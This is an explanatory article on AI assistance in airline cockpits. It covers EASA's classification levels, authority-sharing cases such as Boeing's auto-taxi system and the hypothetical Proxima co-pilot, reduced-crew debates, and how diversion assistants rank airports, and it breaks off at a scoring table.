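# AI assistance and human-AI collaboration in pilots' decisions and actions

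## Cockpit decisions and the levels of AI assistance

AI assistance in the cockpit is the use of artificial intelligence to help pilots make decisions in flight and carry them out. An AI assistant may only gather weather reports and point out a wet runway. It may also propose an airport to land at, or fly the route there once the pilots have chosen it. Some designs let the assistant make certain decisions itself. Airliners have carried automation for decades, but it mostly follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Assistants that learned their behaviour from data are mostly prototypes or design studies, and the European regulator is still working out what evidence to ask for before they fly with passengers.

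### A diversion with two pilots

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) lists technical failures, medical emergencies and bad weather as typical causes. Diversions are rare but expensive, and a poor choice of airport can make the flight less safe. Pilots already have tools for handling diversions, but these are often cumbersome and not connected to each other, which is one reason pilots can imagine using AI here.

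Suppose an airliner is two hours from its destination when the cabin crew report a passenger with chest pains. One airport is 20 minutes away and has a short, wet runway. Another is 35 minutes away, with a long, dry runway and a large hospital in the town.

The two pilots on the flight deck have different jobs. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks what the pilot flying and the aircraft are doing, talks to air traffic control and operates the aircraft's systems. Captains and first officers commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next, so the captain may be the pilot monitoring when the passenger falls ill. In either role, the captain is responsible for the flight and has final authority over where it lands.

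The captain has the final say but does not decide alone. Airlines train their crews in crew resource management, the practice of using all available people, information and equipment, and above all of speaking up. A first officer who thinks the short runway is a mistake must say so, and the captain must listen. Critics of single-pilot airliners rely heavily on this mutual check. *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, in Forbes BiH, summarizes their argument that two pilots share responsibilities, check each other's decisions and train to handle a crisis together. An AI assistant is therefore added to a team that already has a way of catching its own errors.

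### FOR-DEC, step by step

Many airlines teach pilots to work through such a decision in a fixed order, known as FOR-DEC. Zhang and colleagues list the steps as facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, and check.

The crew in the example first establishes how ill the passenger is, whether there is a doctor on board, how much fuel is left, and what the weather and runways are like at the airports within reach. Next the crew lists the options, including continuing to the destination, even if nobody favors it. The crew then considers the risks and benefits of each option. Flying to the nearer airport saves fifteen minutes, but its short, wet runway leaves less room for error in the landing. The farther airport may make up some of that time with a quicker drive to the hospital.

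The dash in FOR-DEC marks a pause for reflection before the crew decides. They can use it to ask whether a fact is missing or out of date, or whether they have settled on an airport only because someone mentioned it first. Pausing has few drawbacks at cruising altitude but more as the aircraft descends, because turning back to another airport then takes extra fuel and time.

After the pause, the captain makes the decision. Execution mostly means dividing the work. The pilot flying turns the aircraft and plans the descent, while the pilot monitoring obtains a clearance, briefs the cabin crew and asks for an ambulance. In the last step, check, the crew compares what is happening with what it expected. If the shower has now drifted over the second airport too, the crew goes back to the facts and starts again.

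FOR-DEC prescribes how crews should decide, but what they actually do is less orderly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on diversions, which found that the decision process begins well before any emergency. During normal flight, pilots monitor their surroundings and keep a backup plan ready, so they may have partly worked out the facts and some of the options by the time the cabin crew call.

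### Four functions that a machine can take over

To say where an assistant enters this process one needs a way of cutting it up that fits machines as well as people. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published one in 2000, and EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, uses it as the base of the classification in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024). The model has four functions, each of which corresponds to a stage of human information processing:

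- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data. In the cockpit, a system might fetch the latest weather reports for every airport within range.
- Information analysis covers working memory and inference. A computer that predicts how much fuel will remain on landing at each airport does this.
- Decision selection (EASA writes "decision-making") is the choice among alternatives. A system that ranks the airports and puts one at the top supports this function.
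- Action implementation is the execution of the choice. An autopilot does it when it flies the new route that the crew has entered.

The model is useful because designers can automate each function to a different degree. An autopilot is highly automated in executing actions but plays no part in choosing an airport. A diversion assistant that ranks airports and leaves the flying to the crew has the opposite profile. A description of how automated a cockpit is therefore needs to specify the function.

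The functions match the steps of FOR-DEC only roughly. Gathering facts is acquisition, weighing risks and benefits is analysis, and execution is action implementation. Listing the options falls somewhere between analysis and choice. No function corresponds to the pause, and the final check is a new round of acquisition and analysis.

### EASA's levels

EASA adds two distinctions to the four functions. The first version of one of them came from a research project called HARVIS, which separated automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function by itself. The other concerns authority, which EASA defines as the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. Where the machine performs a function automatically, EASA uses four words for the hold that the human keeps on it:

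- Directed: the pilot can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- Supervised: the AI takes some decisions and actions in relative independence, the pilot can still intervene in every action, and the two share an awareness of the situation.
- Safeguarded: the human can override the AI on selected matters when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
- Non-supervised: no human takes part in the operation, so nobody can override anything.

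The table below follows Issue 02 for Levels 1A to 3B and, for Level 0, a paper that EASA (2026) presented to the Asia-Pacific directors general of civil aviation in September. The examples for Levels 1B, 2A, 2B and 3A are from EASA, while those for Levels 0, 1A and 3B are illustrations.

| Level | Function given to the AI | Authority left to the pilot or other user | Plain example |
|---|---|---|---|
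| 0: non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making | Untouched | A model sorts engine data in the background and shows the crew nothing |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports information acquisition and analysis | Full | A camera system marks nearby aircraft on a display |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | The assistant suggests a radio frequency; the pilot accepts or amends it |
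| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | The assistant configures the aircraft automatically for the approach |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot shares tasks with one pilot in a reduced-crew aircraft |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | An operator watches a fleet of drones and ends one flight after an alert |
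| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | An aircraft flies with no human involved in the operation |

An assistant that only sorts, predicts or combines information is at level 1A, however much of this it does. It is at 1B once it helps the pilot select among courses of action, even if there are only two or it shows only some of the possible ones. In the medical diversion, a display of the fuel remaining at each airport is human augmentation (1A), and a shortlist of two suitable airports is human assistance (1B).

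Level 2 begins where the machine carries out a course of action automatically. At 2A, it may do so after the pilot has decided. It may also decide by itself to proceed with an automatic landing, provided the pilot can monitor it and still choose to go around. EASA reserves 2B for systems that take over some authority, share situation awareness with the pilot and readjust the division of tasks in real time. The pilot then has only partial authority but remains fully accountable for the operation, because EASA leaves accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. That combination looks uncomfortable and is one reason the boundary around 2B is disputed.

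A system with several functions takes the AI level of its highest-level function, and it keeps that level even when the pilot switches that function off. If the manufacturer is unsure which of two levels applies, EASA tells it to assume the higher one.

Some of the wording is still changing. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft, Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI. Issue 02 had three general levels and no Level 0. The September paper calls the new Level 0 "non-decisional information automation", whereas *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the draft, calls it "low automation". According to the essay, Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether a person interacts directly with the AI.

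Other names have changed too. Issue 02 called all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming". EASA's 2026 texts use cooperation and collaboration instead, and in the essay's reading of the draft, "teaming" applies only to Level 2B. Issue 02 has two names for Level 1B, "human cognitive assistance" in the overview and "human assistance" in the classification table. EASA's 2026 summaries call it assistance.

Augmentation and argumentation are easy to confuse. Augmentation is Level 1A, support for perceiving and understanding. Argumentation is an exchange of reasons for and against a course of action, in which either side may change its position. An assistant that highlights the wet runway augments what the pilot knows. If the pilot then picks the short runway, the assistant objects that the stopping distance is too long, and the pilot answers that the shower has passed and the surface is drying, the two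 are arguing. EASA has no separate level for argumentation. By its definitions, an assistant that argues about the choice of airport must be at least Level 1B, because it influences the choice. In EASA's Level 2B example, the pilot and virtual co-pilot use natural language to readjust their strategies and decisions.

### Automation that has no AI level

Much of what looks like machine intelligence in today's cockpit falls outside the table. A simple altitude alert compares the aircraft's height with the one the crew selected and sounds when the gap exceeds a set value. An autopilot holding a heading measures the error and moves the controls to reduce it. Engineers wrote the rules for both. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how conventional certification depends on such written rules, because developers trace each piece of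 software behaviour to a documented requirement and show by test that the software meets it. With machine learning, engineers train a model on large collections of data, and it picks up statistical relationships that nobody wrote down. The engineers also have to find out how the model behaves in conditions that were scarce in the training data, such as rare weather or an unusual failure.

EASA draws the line in the same place. Under Issue 02, only a system that contains at least one machine-learning model receives an AI level. The draft Issue 03 widens the scope somewhat by adding logic- and knowledge-based AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* defines this as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. According to the essay, a traditional program whose rules are all written into the code and fully traceable still does not count as this kind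 of AI.

A system's AI level can differ from what its authority would suggest. In August 2026 Embraer announced that the Brazilian, American and European authorities had certified its Phenom 300EV business jet with Garmin's Emergency Autoland, which lands the aircraft autonomously if the pilot is incapacitated (Dagouret, 2026, *Embraer Phenom 300EV certifié avec le système Garmin Emergency Autoland*). Judged by authority alone, Autoland resembles the systems in the bottom rows of the table. But Dagouret's report mentions no machine learning, and if the system contains none, it has no AI level under Issue 02. A system that suggests radio frequencies using a trained speech model does far less, but is at Level 1B.

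### What is in service, on trial and on paper

As of early October 2026, certified cockpits contain a great deal of automation but show little sign of certified machine learning. The forecasts for a first European certificate have slipped. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said the agency's framework would allow it to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). According to a brief unsigned background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Soudain expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified in early 2026. In its September paper EASA named no certified system and still listed assistance to aircrew among the applications under exploration. It expected near-term uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic".

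Software that pilots consult outside the certified avionics is developing faster. In July 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight (2026), a supplier of flight-planning software, previewed a connector between its ForeFlight Mobile app and a customer's own ChatGPT account that lets pilots ask about flight plans and places to refuel. The company promised products for airlines and business aviation later in the year. This is a vendor's announcement and provides little evidence of how well the product works.

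Flight trials have tested higher levels in the table. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, CNN reporter and pilot Pete Muntean (2026) describes flying in a Cessna Caravan controlled by Merlin Pilot, a system from the start-up Merlin Labs. A language-processing model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course. The system acted with the pilot's approval, which is close to the description of Level 2A. The aircraft was labelled "experimental", and one demonstration with a mock controller is weak evidence of how the system would perform in busy airspace. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, told Muntean that such systems aim to handle a broader range of unexpected situations than rule-based automation, but that the industry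 still has "a long way to go" in hardening the technology.

Decision aids for airline crews are at an earlier stage. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit decision aid, was one of the finalist projects when developers demonstrated AI systems in Cologne in September 2026. FOR-DEC AI is not certified equipment, and the diversion assistant that Zhang and colleagues tested with 32 professional pilots is a research prototype.

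For airliners, Level 2B exists only as a concept. Proxima, the example of pilot-AI teaming that EASA works through in Issue 02, is a "virtual use case". A virtual co-pilot would make most sense in a reduced-crew aircraft, but that is not close either. Forbes BiH reports that EASA research in 2025 found that current technology could not guarantee the same level of safety with one pilot as with two. Pilots' organisations also object on principle. The European Cockpit Association, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, accepts AI that supports analysis but wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority". A Level 1 assistant can meet that condition, and perhaps a 2A assistant can too, since the pilot keeps full authority. A 2B system cannot, because by definition it leaves the pilot with only partial authority.

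## How tasks and authority are divided between pilot and AI

It is harder to decide whether a specific system leaves the pilot with full authority than it appears from the table of levels. In Issue 02, EASA classifies a tool that suggests radio frequencies, an experimental Boeing system that taxis the aircraft, and Proxima, the imagined virtual co-pilot. All three are close to a boundary between levels, and EASA's reasoning about the Boeing system conflicts with its own rule.

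### A suggested radio frequency

When an airliner passes from one controller's airspace to the next, the controller reads out a new radio frequency, and a pilot repeats it and tunes the radio. In EASA's example, an AI assistant uses speech recognition to pick the frequency out of the controller's transmission and offers it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning. EASA expects this to reduce workload, or to help a pilot confirm a number that was hard to hear.

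The frequency tool is at 1B because the pilot chooses whether to accept or amend its suggestion. If it only transcribed the controller's words, it would be human augmentation (1A).

The boundary with 2A is less clear. EASA allows the tool either to display the frequency for the pilot to tune by hand or to enter it into the avionics automatically once the pilot has accepted it. EASA puts both versions at 1B and adds only that they will require "a different level of assessment". But it places an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach at 2A, even if the pilot made the decision. In that case, as with the automatic version of the frequency tool, the machine carries out what the pilot has decided.

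Issue 02 is inconsistent about who implements actions at Level 1. In the overview, EASA writes that the user implements all of them. In a note to the classification guidance, it writes that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically and that this does not affect its level.

One could separate the cases by their consequences. A number in the radio's standby position changes nothing until the pilot switches to it, whereas flaps and landing gear change how the aircraft flies. This distinction is sensible, but EASA does not state it as a test. A manufacturer that followed EASA's advice to assume the higher level when in doubt might well choose 2A.

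EASA also lists complacency and overreliance as risks of the tool. These risks matter most when the audio is poor and the pilot most wants a check. The assistant's suggestion is then a weak check because it is based on the same garbled transmission the pilot heard.

### Boeing's auto-taxi system

Before an aircraft taxis, a ground controller gives the crew a clearance, which names the route and any points where the aircraft must stop. A pilot reads it back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Boeing is researching a system that does most of this work, under an innovation partnership contract with EASA. EASA describes how it would handle an arrival at Seattle-Tacoma:

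1. The aircraft leaves the runway and ground control radios a clearance. The system recognises the flight's call sign, checks that the message is valid and processes the instructions.
2. The system reads the clearance back to the controller and requests clarification if necessary. The crew monitors the exchange and can correct it.
3. The system locates the aircraft on the airport map, plans a route from the clearance that the crew has confirmed, and displays it.
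4. The crew checks the route, amends it if necessary and activates the system.
5. The system operates the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects obstacles, and the system stops for them, follows them or goes around them.
6. If the controller changes the clearance on the way, the system adjusts the route and reads back the change.

The crew can override or disconnect the system while the aircraft is moving. Two pilots are still on the flight deck, but the one who would normally steer now monitors.

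The system controls the aircraft, so it is above Level 1. EASA puts it at 2A rather than 2B mainly because its job is fixed in advance. It taxis the aircraft to a place the crew has approved, and the crew and the system do not trade tasks while taxiing.

The sixth step is less settled than the fourth. In EASA's list of responsibilities, the system requests the pilot's approval of a route before executing it. But the scenario mentions no new approval when the controller changes the clearance and the system adjusts the route. If the aircraft keeps rolling while the crew studies the new route, approval gives the crew less protection than it did before the aircraft started moving. As a safeguard, the aircraft still stops at every hold-short point, such as the edge of a runway, unless the clearance allows it to continue.

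### The readback and the highest-level rule

The second step conflicts with EASA's rule. EASA acknowledges that the crew can override the system at any point except when it reads back a clearance, because no pilot approves the words before the system transmits them. By EASA's definition, the system therefore has some authority over the readback and the pilots have only partial authority, which puts it in category 2B.

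Nevertheless, the case study keeps the system at 2A, on the grounds that a system should receive the level it most closely matches and that one or a few features of a higher level should not raise it. However, the general rule in the same document gives a system the highest level it meets, "considering its full capability". Under that rule, the system would be 2B if the readback is a 2B function, even if everything else is 2A.

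EASA warns manufacturers against dividing a system into small functions, because they may then classify it too high based on functions the user is not supposed to oversee. Although the readback is a small part of taxiing to the gate, the crew is supposed to oversee the radio exchange, so the reason for the warning does not apply.

The better argument is that 2B requires three things: some authority, shared situation awareness and a division of tasks that can change in real time. The auto-taxi system has only the first, so 2A is arguably the highest level it meets. Consistent with this, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, interpret an earlier EASA text as describing a 2A system as an agent that completes tasks on the operator's demand, and a 2B system as one that can take initiative and negotiate. A readback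 is arguably just part of a task that the crew has already requested.

Under this reading, however, the auto-taxi system still does not match the 2A row, in which the pilot keeps full authority. A designer could also give a system considerable authority and stay at 2A, as long as the system never renegotiated who does what. That would be odd, because EASA separated 2A from 2B on the basis of authority.

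In practice, letting the system make readbacks gives it little authority. If it mishears a taxiway name, the readback exposes the mistake to the controller, just as a pilot's would. But the crew cannot catch the error before the transmission, and can correct it afterwards only with another call, on a frequency that may be busy.

The label matters more than the readback because it affects how much the manufacturer has to show. EASA wrote most of its objectives for human-AI teaming, such as sharing situation awareness and proposing alternatives, with 2B systems in mind, so a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the 2A label.

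It is unclear whether Proposed Issue 03 resolves the conflict. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention the classification rule. In its September 2026 paper, EASA describes Level 2 as one band, in which the system performs automatic decisions or actions under human oversight. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft separates the levels by whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision and how much authority the AI has. If the AI's authority determines whether a system is 2A or 2B, the case for putting auto-taxi at 2B is stronger, but the essay does not discuss auto-taxi.

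The ambiguity could also end up in binding rules, because EASA has named Issue 02 as the basis for its AI rulemaking task. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025 and told Halldale that it classifies AI systems "based on their level of authority". Regulators will then need to know whether making an unapproved radio call counts as authority.

### Allocation schemes and patterns

The auto-taxi system has one fixed job. EASA uses two terms to describe assistants with several jobs. The allocation scheme is the set of all tasks the AI may be given, and the allocation pattern is the set of tasks it has at a particular moment.

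EASA's example is a system that manages altitude. Its scheme includes moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending and retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude, engaging the autopilot and setting thrust. It can access only what affects altitude. During the initial climb, its pattern may include flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed. In cruise, the pattern may include only monitoring and managing speed to maintain altitude.

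The pattern at any time is a subset of the scheme, which is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the designer also sets the pattern in advance, while at 2B the pattern is dynamic. A system that removes the flaps from its pattern at the top of the climb may therefore still be 2A, if the designer specified that change. It is closer to 2B if the pilot and the AI can agree in flight to divide the work differently.

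In this example, the climb pattern of a system that is supposed to control only altitude includes the ailerons. This is slightly puzzling, because ailerons roll the aircraft and affect altitude only indirectly. A purpose such as "manage altitude" evidently does not determine which controls the AI may move, so a manufacturer would have to list them.

EASA also requires that a task belong to either the pilot or the AI at any one time, not both. In its example, the AI manages speed during a descent using the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles.

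The pilot's and the AI's tasks are defined separately, but the aircraft's physics links them. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft accelerates, and the AI has to reduce thrust or extend the airbrakes to hold the speed. Once the throttles are at idle and the airbrakes are fully out, the AI can do nothing more to slow the aircraft. The pilot has to know this before steepening the descent further.

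The division must also respect the pilot's right to intervene in every action at Level 2. The most sensible interpretation is that a pilot who moves the throttles takes back the speed task, which changes the division of tasks. The AI has to register this change, or it might treat the pilot's thrust setting as an error and move the throttles back.

### Changing the division in flight

Objective HF-09 in Issue 02 covers such changes. EASA asks the manufacturer for a system that can change the allocation pattern on its own, accept a change to it, or both. EASA compares this allocation to the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. Airlines define those roles through their procedures, but with a collaborative AI, the manufacturer would define the roles during development.

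EASA distinguishes between macro and micro adjustments to the division of tasks. In a macro adjustment, the pilot might tell the AI to handle communications for the rest of the flight. In a micro adjustment, a pilot who is busy on the radio might ask it to perform a single check. EASA wants both the pilot and the AI to stay in the loop and to know how well the other understands the situation.

In both examples the pilot gives the AI a task. Handovers that the AI initiates are harder. An AI might need to return the radio because it can no longer understand the controller, or it might propose to take over navigation because the pilot seems overloaded. The objective covers these cases, but EASA does not specify whether the pilot can refuse, how long the exchange may take or who has the task in the meantime. Two human pilots settle this aloud. One says "You have control", and the other confirms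 with "I have control". A pilot and an AI would need an equally unambiguous exchange for every task that can pass between them.

EASA also envisages that operators could tailor the system to their own needs. This is reasonable, since airlines already have their own procedures, but pilots who change employer could find the same assistant doing different jobs.

### Proxima, from Paris to Frankfurt

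EASA invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large transport aircraft with one pilot on board, because it found "no compelling example" of a Level 2 system beyond research. The human pilot is the pilot-in-command and has much the same role as a captain today, but less authority over certain tasks. A controller who doubts that Proxima is working properly is expected to tell the pilot.

In EASA's scenario, the aircraft is descending at flight level 100, or roughly 10,000 feet, on a flight from Paris Charles de Gaulle to Frankfurt. The pilot is following an arrival route with the flight management system, the computer that stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. The pilot will then use an instrument landing system, which guides aircraft to the runway by radio beams, to approach runway 25R. During the approach, the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot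 disconnects. The pilot has to make constant control inputs by hand and decides to continue the approach and land.

The table combines this scenario with the tasks and capabilities that EASA gives Proxima. The last column contains the points that EASA leaves open.

| Stage | Pilot | Proxima | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent before the failure | Navigates with the flight management system | Follows the pilot's activity, the displays, the aircraft's position and communications | Who enters data in the flight management system, which EASA lists as Proxima's task |
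| Loss of the autopilot | Takes over manual flying | Identifies and manages the failure | Whether the failure also affects Proxima's data or controls |
| Decision to continue | Decides to land manually | Can interpret information and start a conversation | Whether an objection from Proxima can delay the decision |
| Division of the remaining work | Flies by hand and can override Proxima | Can handle navigation entries, communications and systems | Who starts the reallocation, and whether the pilot must confirm it |
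| Configuration for landing | Can override Proxima's actions | Can configure the aircraft, including extending the landing gear | Whether the pilot must acknowledge the action first |
| Deviation from the approach path | Corrects the path by hand | Monitors the aircraft, the pilot's state and any deviation, and intervenes "where appropriate" | What counts as appropriate, and whether Proxima can move the flight controls |

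The pilot and Proxima have different information. The pilot feels how the aircraft responds and has to concentrate on the flight instruments, while Proxima's situation representation can cover many more parameters at once. EASA also wants Proxima to identify mismatches between its own information and what the displays show the pilot. For example, Proxima should respond if the pilot has not opened a new wind report that arrived by data link.

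Sharing a picture of the situation has a drawback, though. EASA asks that the shared awareness reflect the pilot's, and that the system be able to modify its own picture at the pilot's request. This helps if the AI is wrong. But if the pilot wrongly believes that the flaps are set for landing and Proxima accepts this on the pilot's instruction, the team loses its second opinion. A human first officer could keep disagreeing. EASA's separate objectives on detecting poor decisions require the AI to keep an independent picture, so there must be some limit to what the pilot can change.

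Authority over the landing gear is also uncertain. In its guidance on explanations, EASA says that the crew should receive information, "for acknowledgement or not", before an action involving the landing gear, because it affects the aircraft's performance. The pilot has a veto if Proxima must wait for acknowledgement, but if Proxima only announces the action, the pilot has to notice and object in time.

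Parts of the scenario contradict each other. The autopilot is lost, but Proxima later monitors "the still functioning AP". A partly working autopilot might give Proxima a way to fly the aircraft if the pilot stopped responding. The paragraph on Proxima's expected benefits also repeats the one for the frequency tool, including the reference to poor audio quality. Proxima is best treated as a sketch of what EASA has in mind, and it provides no evidence that such a system could work.

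Proxima is hardest to classify when the pilot is incapacitated. A Level 2 system requires a human who can intervene in every decision or action, whereas at Level 3A the human can intervene only where safety requires it. EASA says Proxima can detect an incapacitated pilot and adapt its level of support, but does not say what Proxima does next.

If Proxima landed the aircraft with an unconscious pilot, nobody on board could override it, which looks like Level 3. Under the highest-level rule, this capability would seem to move Proxima out of 2B even if it were rarely used. Without the capability, the airliner has no way to handle the loss of its only pilot unless someone on the ground can take over. A virtual co-pilot that fully replaces a human one therefore probably cannot be a purely Level 2 system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the proposed Issue 03 addresses people who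 intervene remotely upon an alert, but under Level 3.

### Whether the pilot can always intervene

EASA's case for leaving accountability with the pilot at Level 2 depends on the pilot's ability to intervene. A designer can provide an override for every action, but to use it effectively the pilot must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, have enough time to respond and have a control that works. If, hypothetically, a pilot had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each condition, given that the earlier ones were met, the intervention would succeed in only about 81 per cent of cases, so a team can fail fairly often even when it does well at every step.

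EASA writes in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Users can fail to notice changes that an AI system displays. The available example comes from a control tower, where Kirwan and colleagues describe the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Arrows on the controllers' display marked a change of sequence, but some participants in the first validation missed them. The paper does not report how many, and the participants were controllers rather than pilots, so the example does not establish how often pilots miss such changes.

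The team also considered a broken connection between the AI and the display. The controller would then keep seeing the old sequence, with no sign on the screen that it was out of date. In the Proxima scenario, a pilot concentrating on flying by hand could miss a wrong entry in the flight management system. EASA deliberately chose a scenario in which the pilot is busy, which makes it a good test of teamwork but leaves the pilot little attention for supervising the AI.

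Kirwan and colleagues examined what happens when the tower assistant changes the sequence while one controller is taking over from another. The incoming controller has to build a mental picture immediately. The analysis led to a recommendation to add a short briefing about the assistant to the handover checklist, whereas a pilot gets no such briefing when the autopilot disconnects in descent.

EASA wants the AI to diagnose its own failures and to distinguish between not functioning, producing inappropriate output and relying on unreliable information. The pilot needs to know which failure has occurred. If the AI has stopped, the pilot has to take over its tasks. If it is producing inappropriate output, the pilot also has to check what it has already done. Unreliable information is potentially worse, because the pilot's own displays may depend on the same data.

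EASA's auto-taxi case lists a standard maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, or 10 knots in turns. At 30 knots the aircraft covers about 15 metres per second. If a pilot takes four seconds to recognise a wrong turn and reach the brakes, the aircraft travels roughly 60 metres before it starts to slow down, or about 20 metres at 10 knots. The pilot has no time to intervene before the readback, because the system speaks without waiting for approval.

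Objective HF-04 calls for information early enough to allow "timely intervention", but EASA does not specify a number of seconds. EASA also does not say what happens if the AI requests a cross-check and the pilot is too busy to answer. The landing gear may stay up if the system treats silence as refusal, but if it treats silence as consent, the AI has in effect decided alone. A manufacturer has to choose between the two for every action, and this choice affects authority at least as much as the system's label does.

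In the auto-taxi design, the aircraft's existing control systems translate commands from both the pilot and the automation into movements of the brakes, steering and engines. A fault in these shared systems could stop both from controlling the aircraft, and disconnecting the automation would not restore the pilot's control.

Proxima presents the opposite problem. Even if the off switch works perfectly, a pilot who distrusts Proxima and turns it off must fly by hand while also managing the radio, navigation, landing gear and failure checklist. EASA requires the AI to tell the user about the consequences of deactivating it, but the pilot still has to do all these tasks. In a two-pilot aircraft the other pilot can take some of them on, so the switch is far more useful there. The claim that the pilot can always intervene is therefore weakest in the reduced-crew aircraft for which EASA imagined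 Proxima.

### Flying with fewer pilots

There are two main proposals for reducing the number of pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other is alone at the controls. In single-pilot operations, one pilot is responsible for the whole flight. Long-haul flights often carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting, so extended minimum-crew operations would save money while keeping two pilots in the cockpit for take-off and landing.

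A consortium led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, studied both proposals for EASA. Its 2025 report concluded that, with current cockpits, there was not sufficient evidence that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as today's two-pilot operations. Its concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of cross-checking. The researchers did not measure a higher accident rate, but the lack of evidence for equal safety matters to a regulator that has to approve the change. Since extended minimum-crew operations are the milder proposal, the case for single-pilot airliners is presumably harder to make.

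*An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that NASA ran with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Eighteen airline crews flew normal flights and flights with system failures in a motion simulator, under two-pilot, reduced-crew and single-pilot conditions. With one pilot instead of two, workload was significantly higher and the pilots rated safety and performance significantly worse, but they overcame the failures in every crew arrangement.

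That last result is weak evidence that smaller crews are equally safe, though their supporters can cite it. When *n* independent trials produce no accident, the accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence. Three hundred flights without an accident are therefore compatible with one accident in every hundred flights, a rate no airline could accept. The workload results are more informative because they measure how much spare capacity the pilot has before something goes wrong.

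The experiment also used the flight deck equipment of its time, without an AI teammate, so it shows what an assistant would have to make up for but not whether one would succeed. A fair test of Proxima's premise would compare a two-pilot crew with a single pilot who has a working assistant, and would include flights on which the assistant fails.

Airbus has pursued extended minimum-crew operations for its A350, and Dassault has done so for its Falcon 10X business jet. The European Cockpit Association, the US Air Line Pilots Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations campaign to keep two pilots at the controls. Both the manufacturers and the pilots' associations have an economic interest in the outcome. But the pilots' safety argument that a second pilot catches errors and can take over when the first cannot is consistent with the 2025 study.

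As of early October 2026, airliners still fly with at least two pilots, but research on single-pilot flight continues. One use case in the European HAIKU project, to which Kirwan and colleagues belong, is an AI that supports a single pilot in an emergency.

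## How an assistant finds and ranks options

A pilot with full authority over a diversion still chooses among the airports that someone or something has proposed. When an assistant draws up the list, it works through a series of calculations, and an error in an early step can carry through to the result without being visible there.

### From data to a list

An assistant starts with data from the aircraft's sensors, weather reports, and databases of airports and terrain. The data can be noisy, out of date or missing. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the equipment that warns pilots about other aircraft and describes two sources of error. The altitude in a transponder's radio reply contains rounding errors, and estimates of another aircraft's bearing have errors that persist from one reading to the next, so averaging a few readings does little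 to remove them.

The assistant then combines the data into a situation representation, which is its model of the aircraft and the surroundings. At this step it can attach a measurement to the wrong aircraft, or assume that a damaged wing still produces normal lift. It can also lose information about how uncertain the data were. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, works from a single best estimate of where the other aircraft is. ACAS X, its intended successor, keeps a set of possible situations with a probability for each.

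The assistant next lists candidate options, and its typical error at this step is omission. As Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues explain in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, NASA's planner for damaged aircraft considers only recognised airports and runways, so it never lists a field or a highway, even if no runway is within reach. Pilots can reject a bad option on the screen, but they have to think of a missing one themselves.

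The assistant removes candidates that the aircraft cannot use, such as a closed runway or an airport beyond its range. It can wrongly remove an open airport if a closure notice is outdated, or keep a closed one if a notice is missing. It then scores the rest, usually by combining several criteria into one number. Even with perfect data, the score can be wrong if the designers left out a criterion or gave one too much weight.

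In the last step, the assistant displays its options, and the display can leave out information that the assistant had. In NASA's simulator, the planner and the flight management system shared a small monochrome screen. The planner showed up to five options per page and marked the main risks of each with two-letter codes, which could not show how severe a risk was. A list also goes out of date as the aircraft moves. In one simulator run, the first route required a right turn that was no longer practical by the time the crew had decided.

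### Three airports and four weights

A weighted sum is the simplest way to score options. In this invented example, an assistant has found three airports for a diversion and scores each from 0 to 1 on four criteria, with 1 as the best. It multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each airport.

| | Time | Runway margin | Weather | Ground services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
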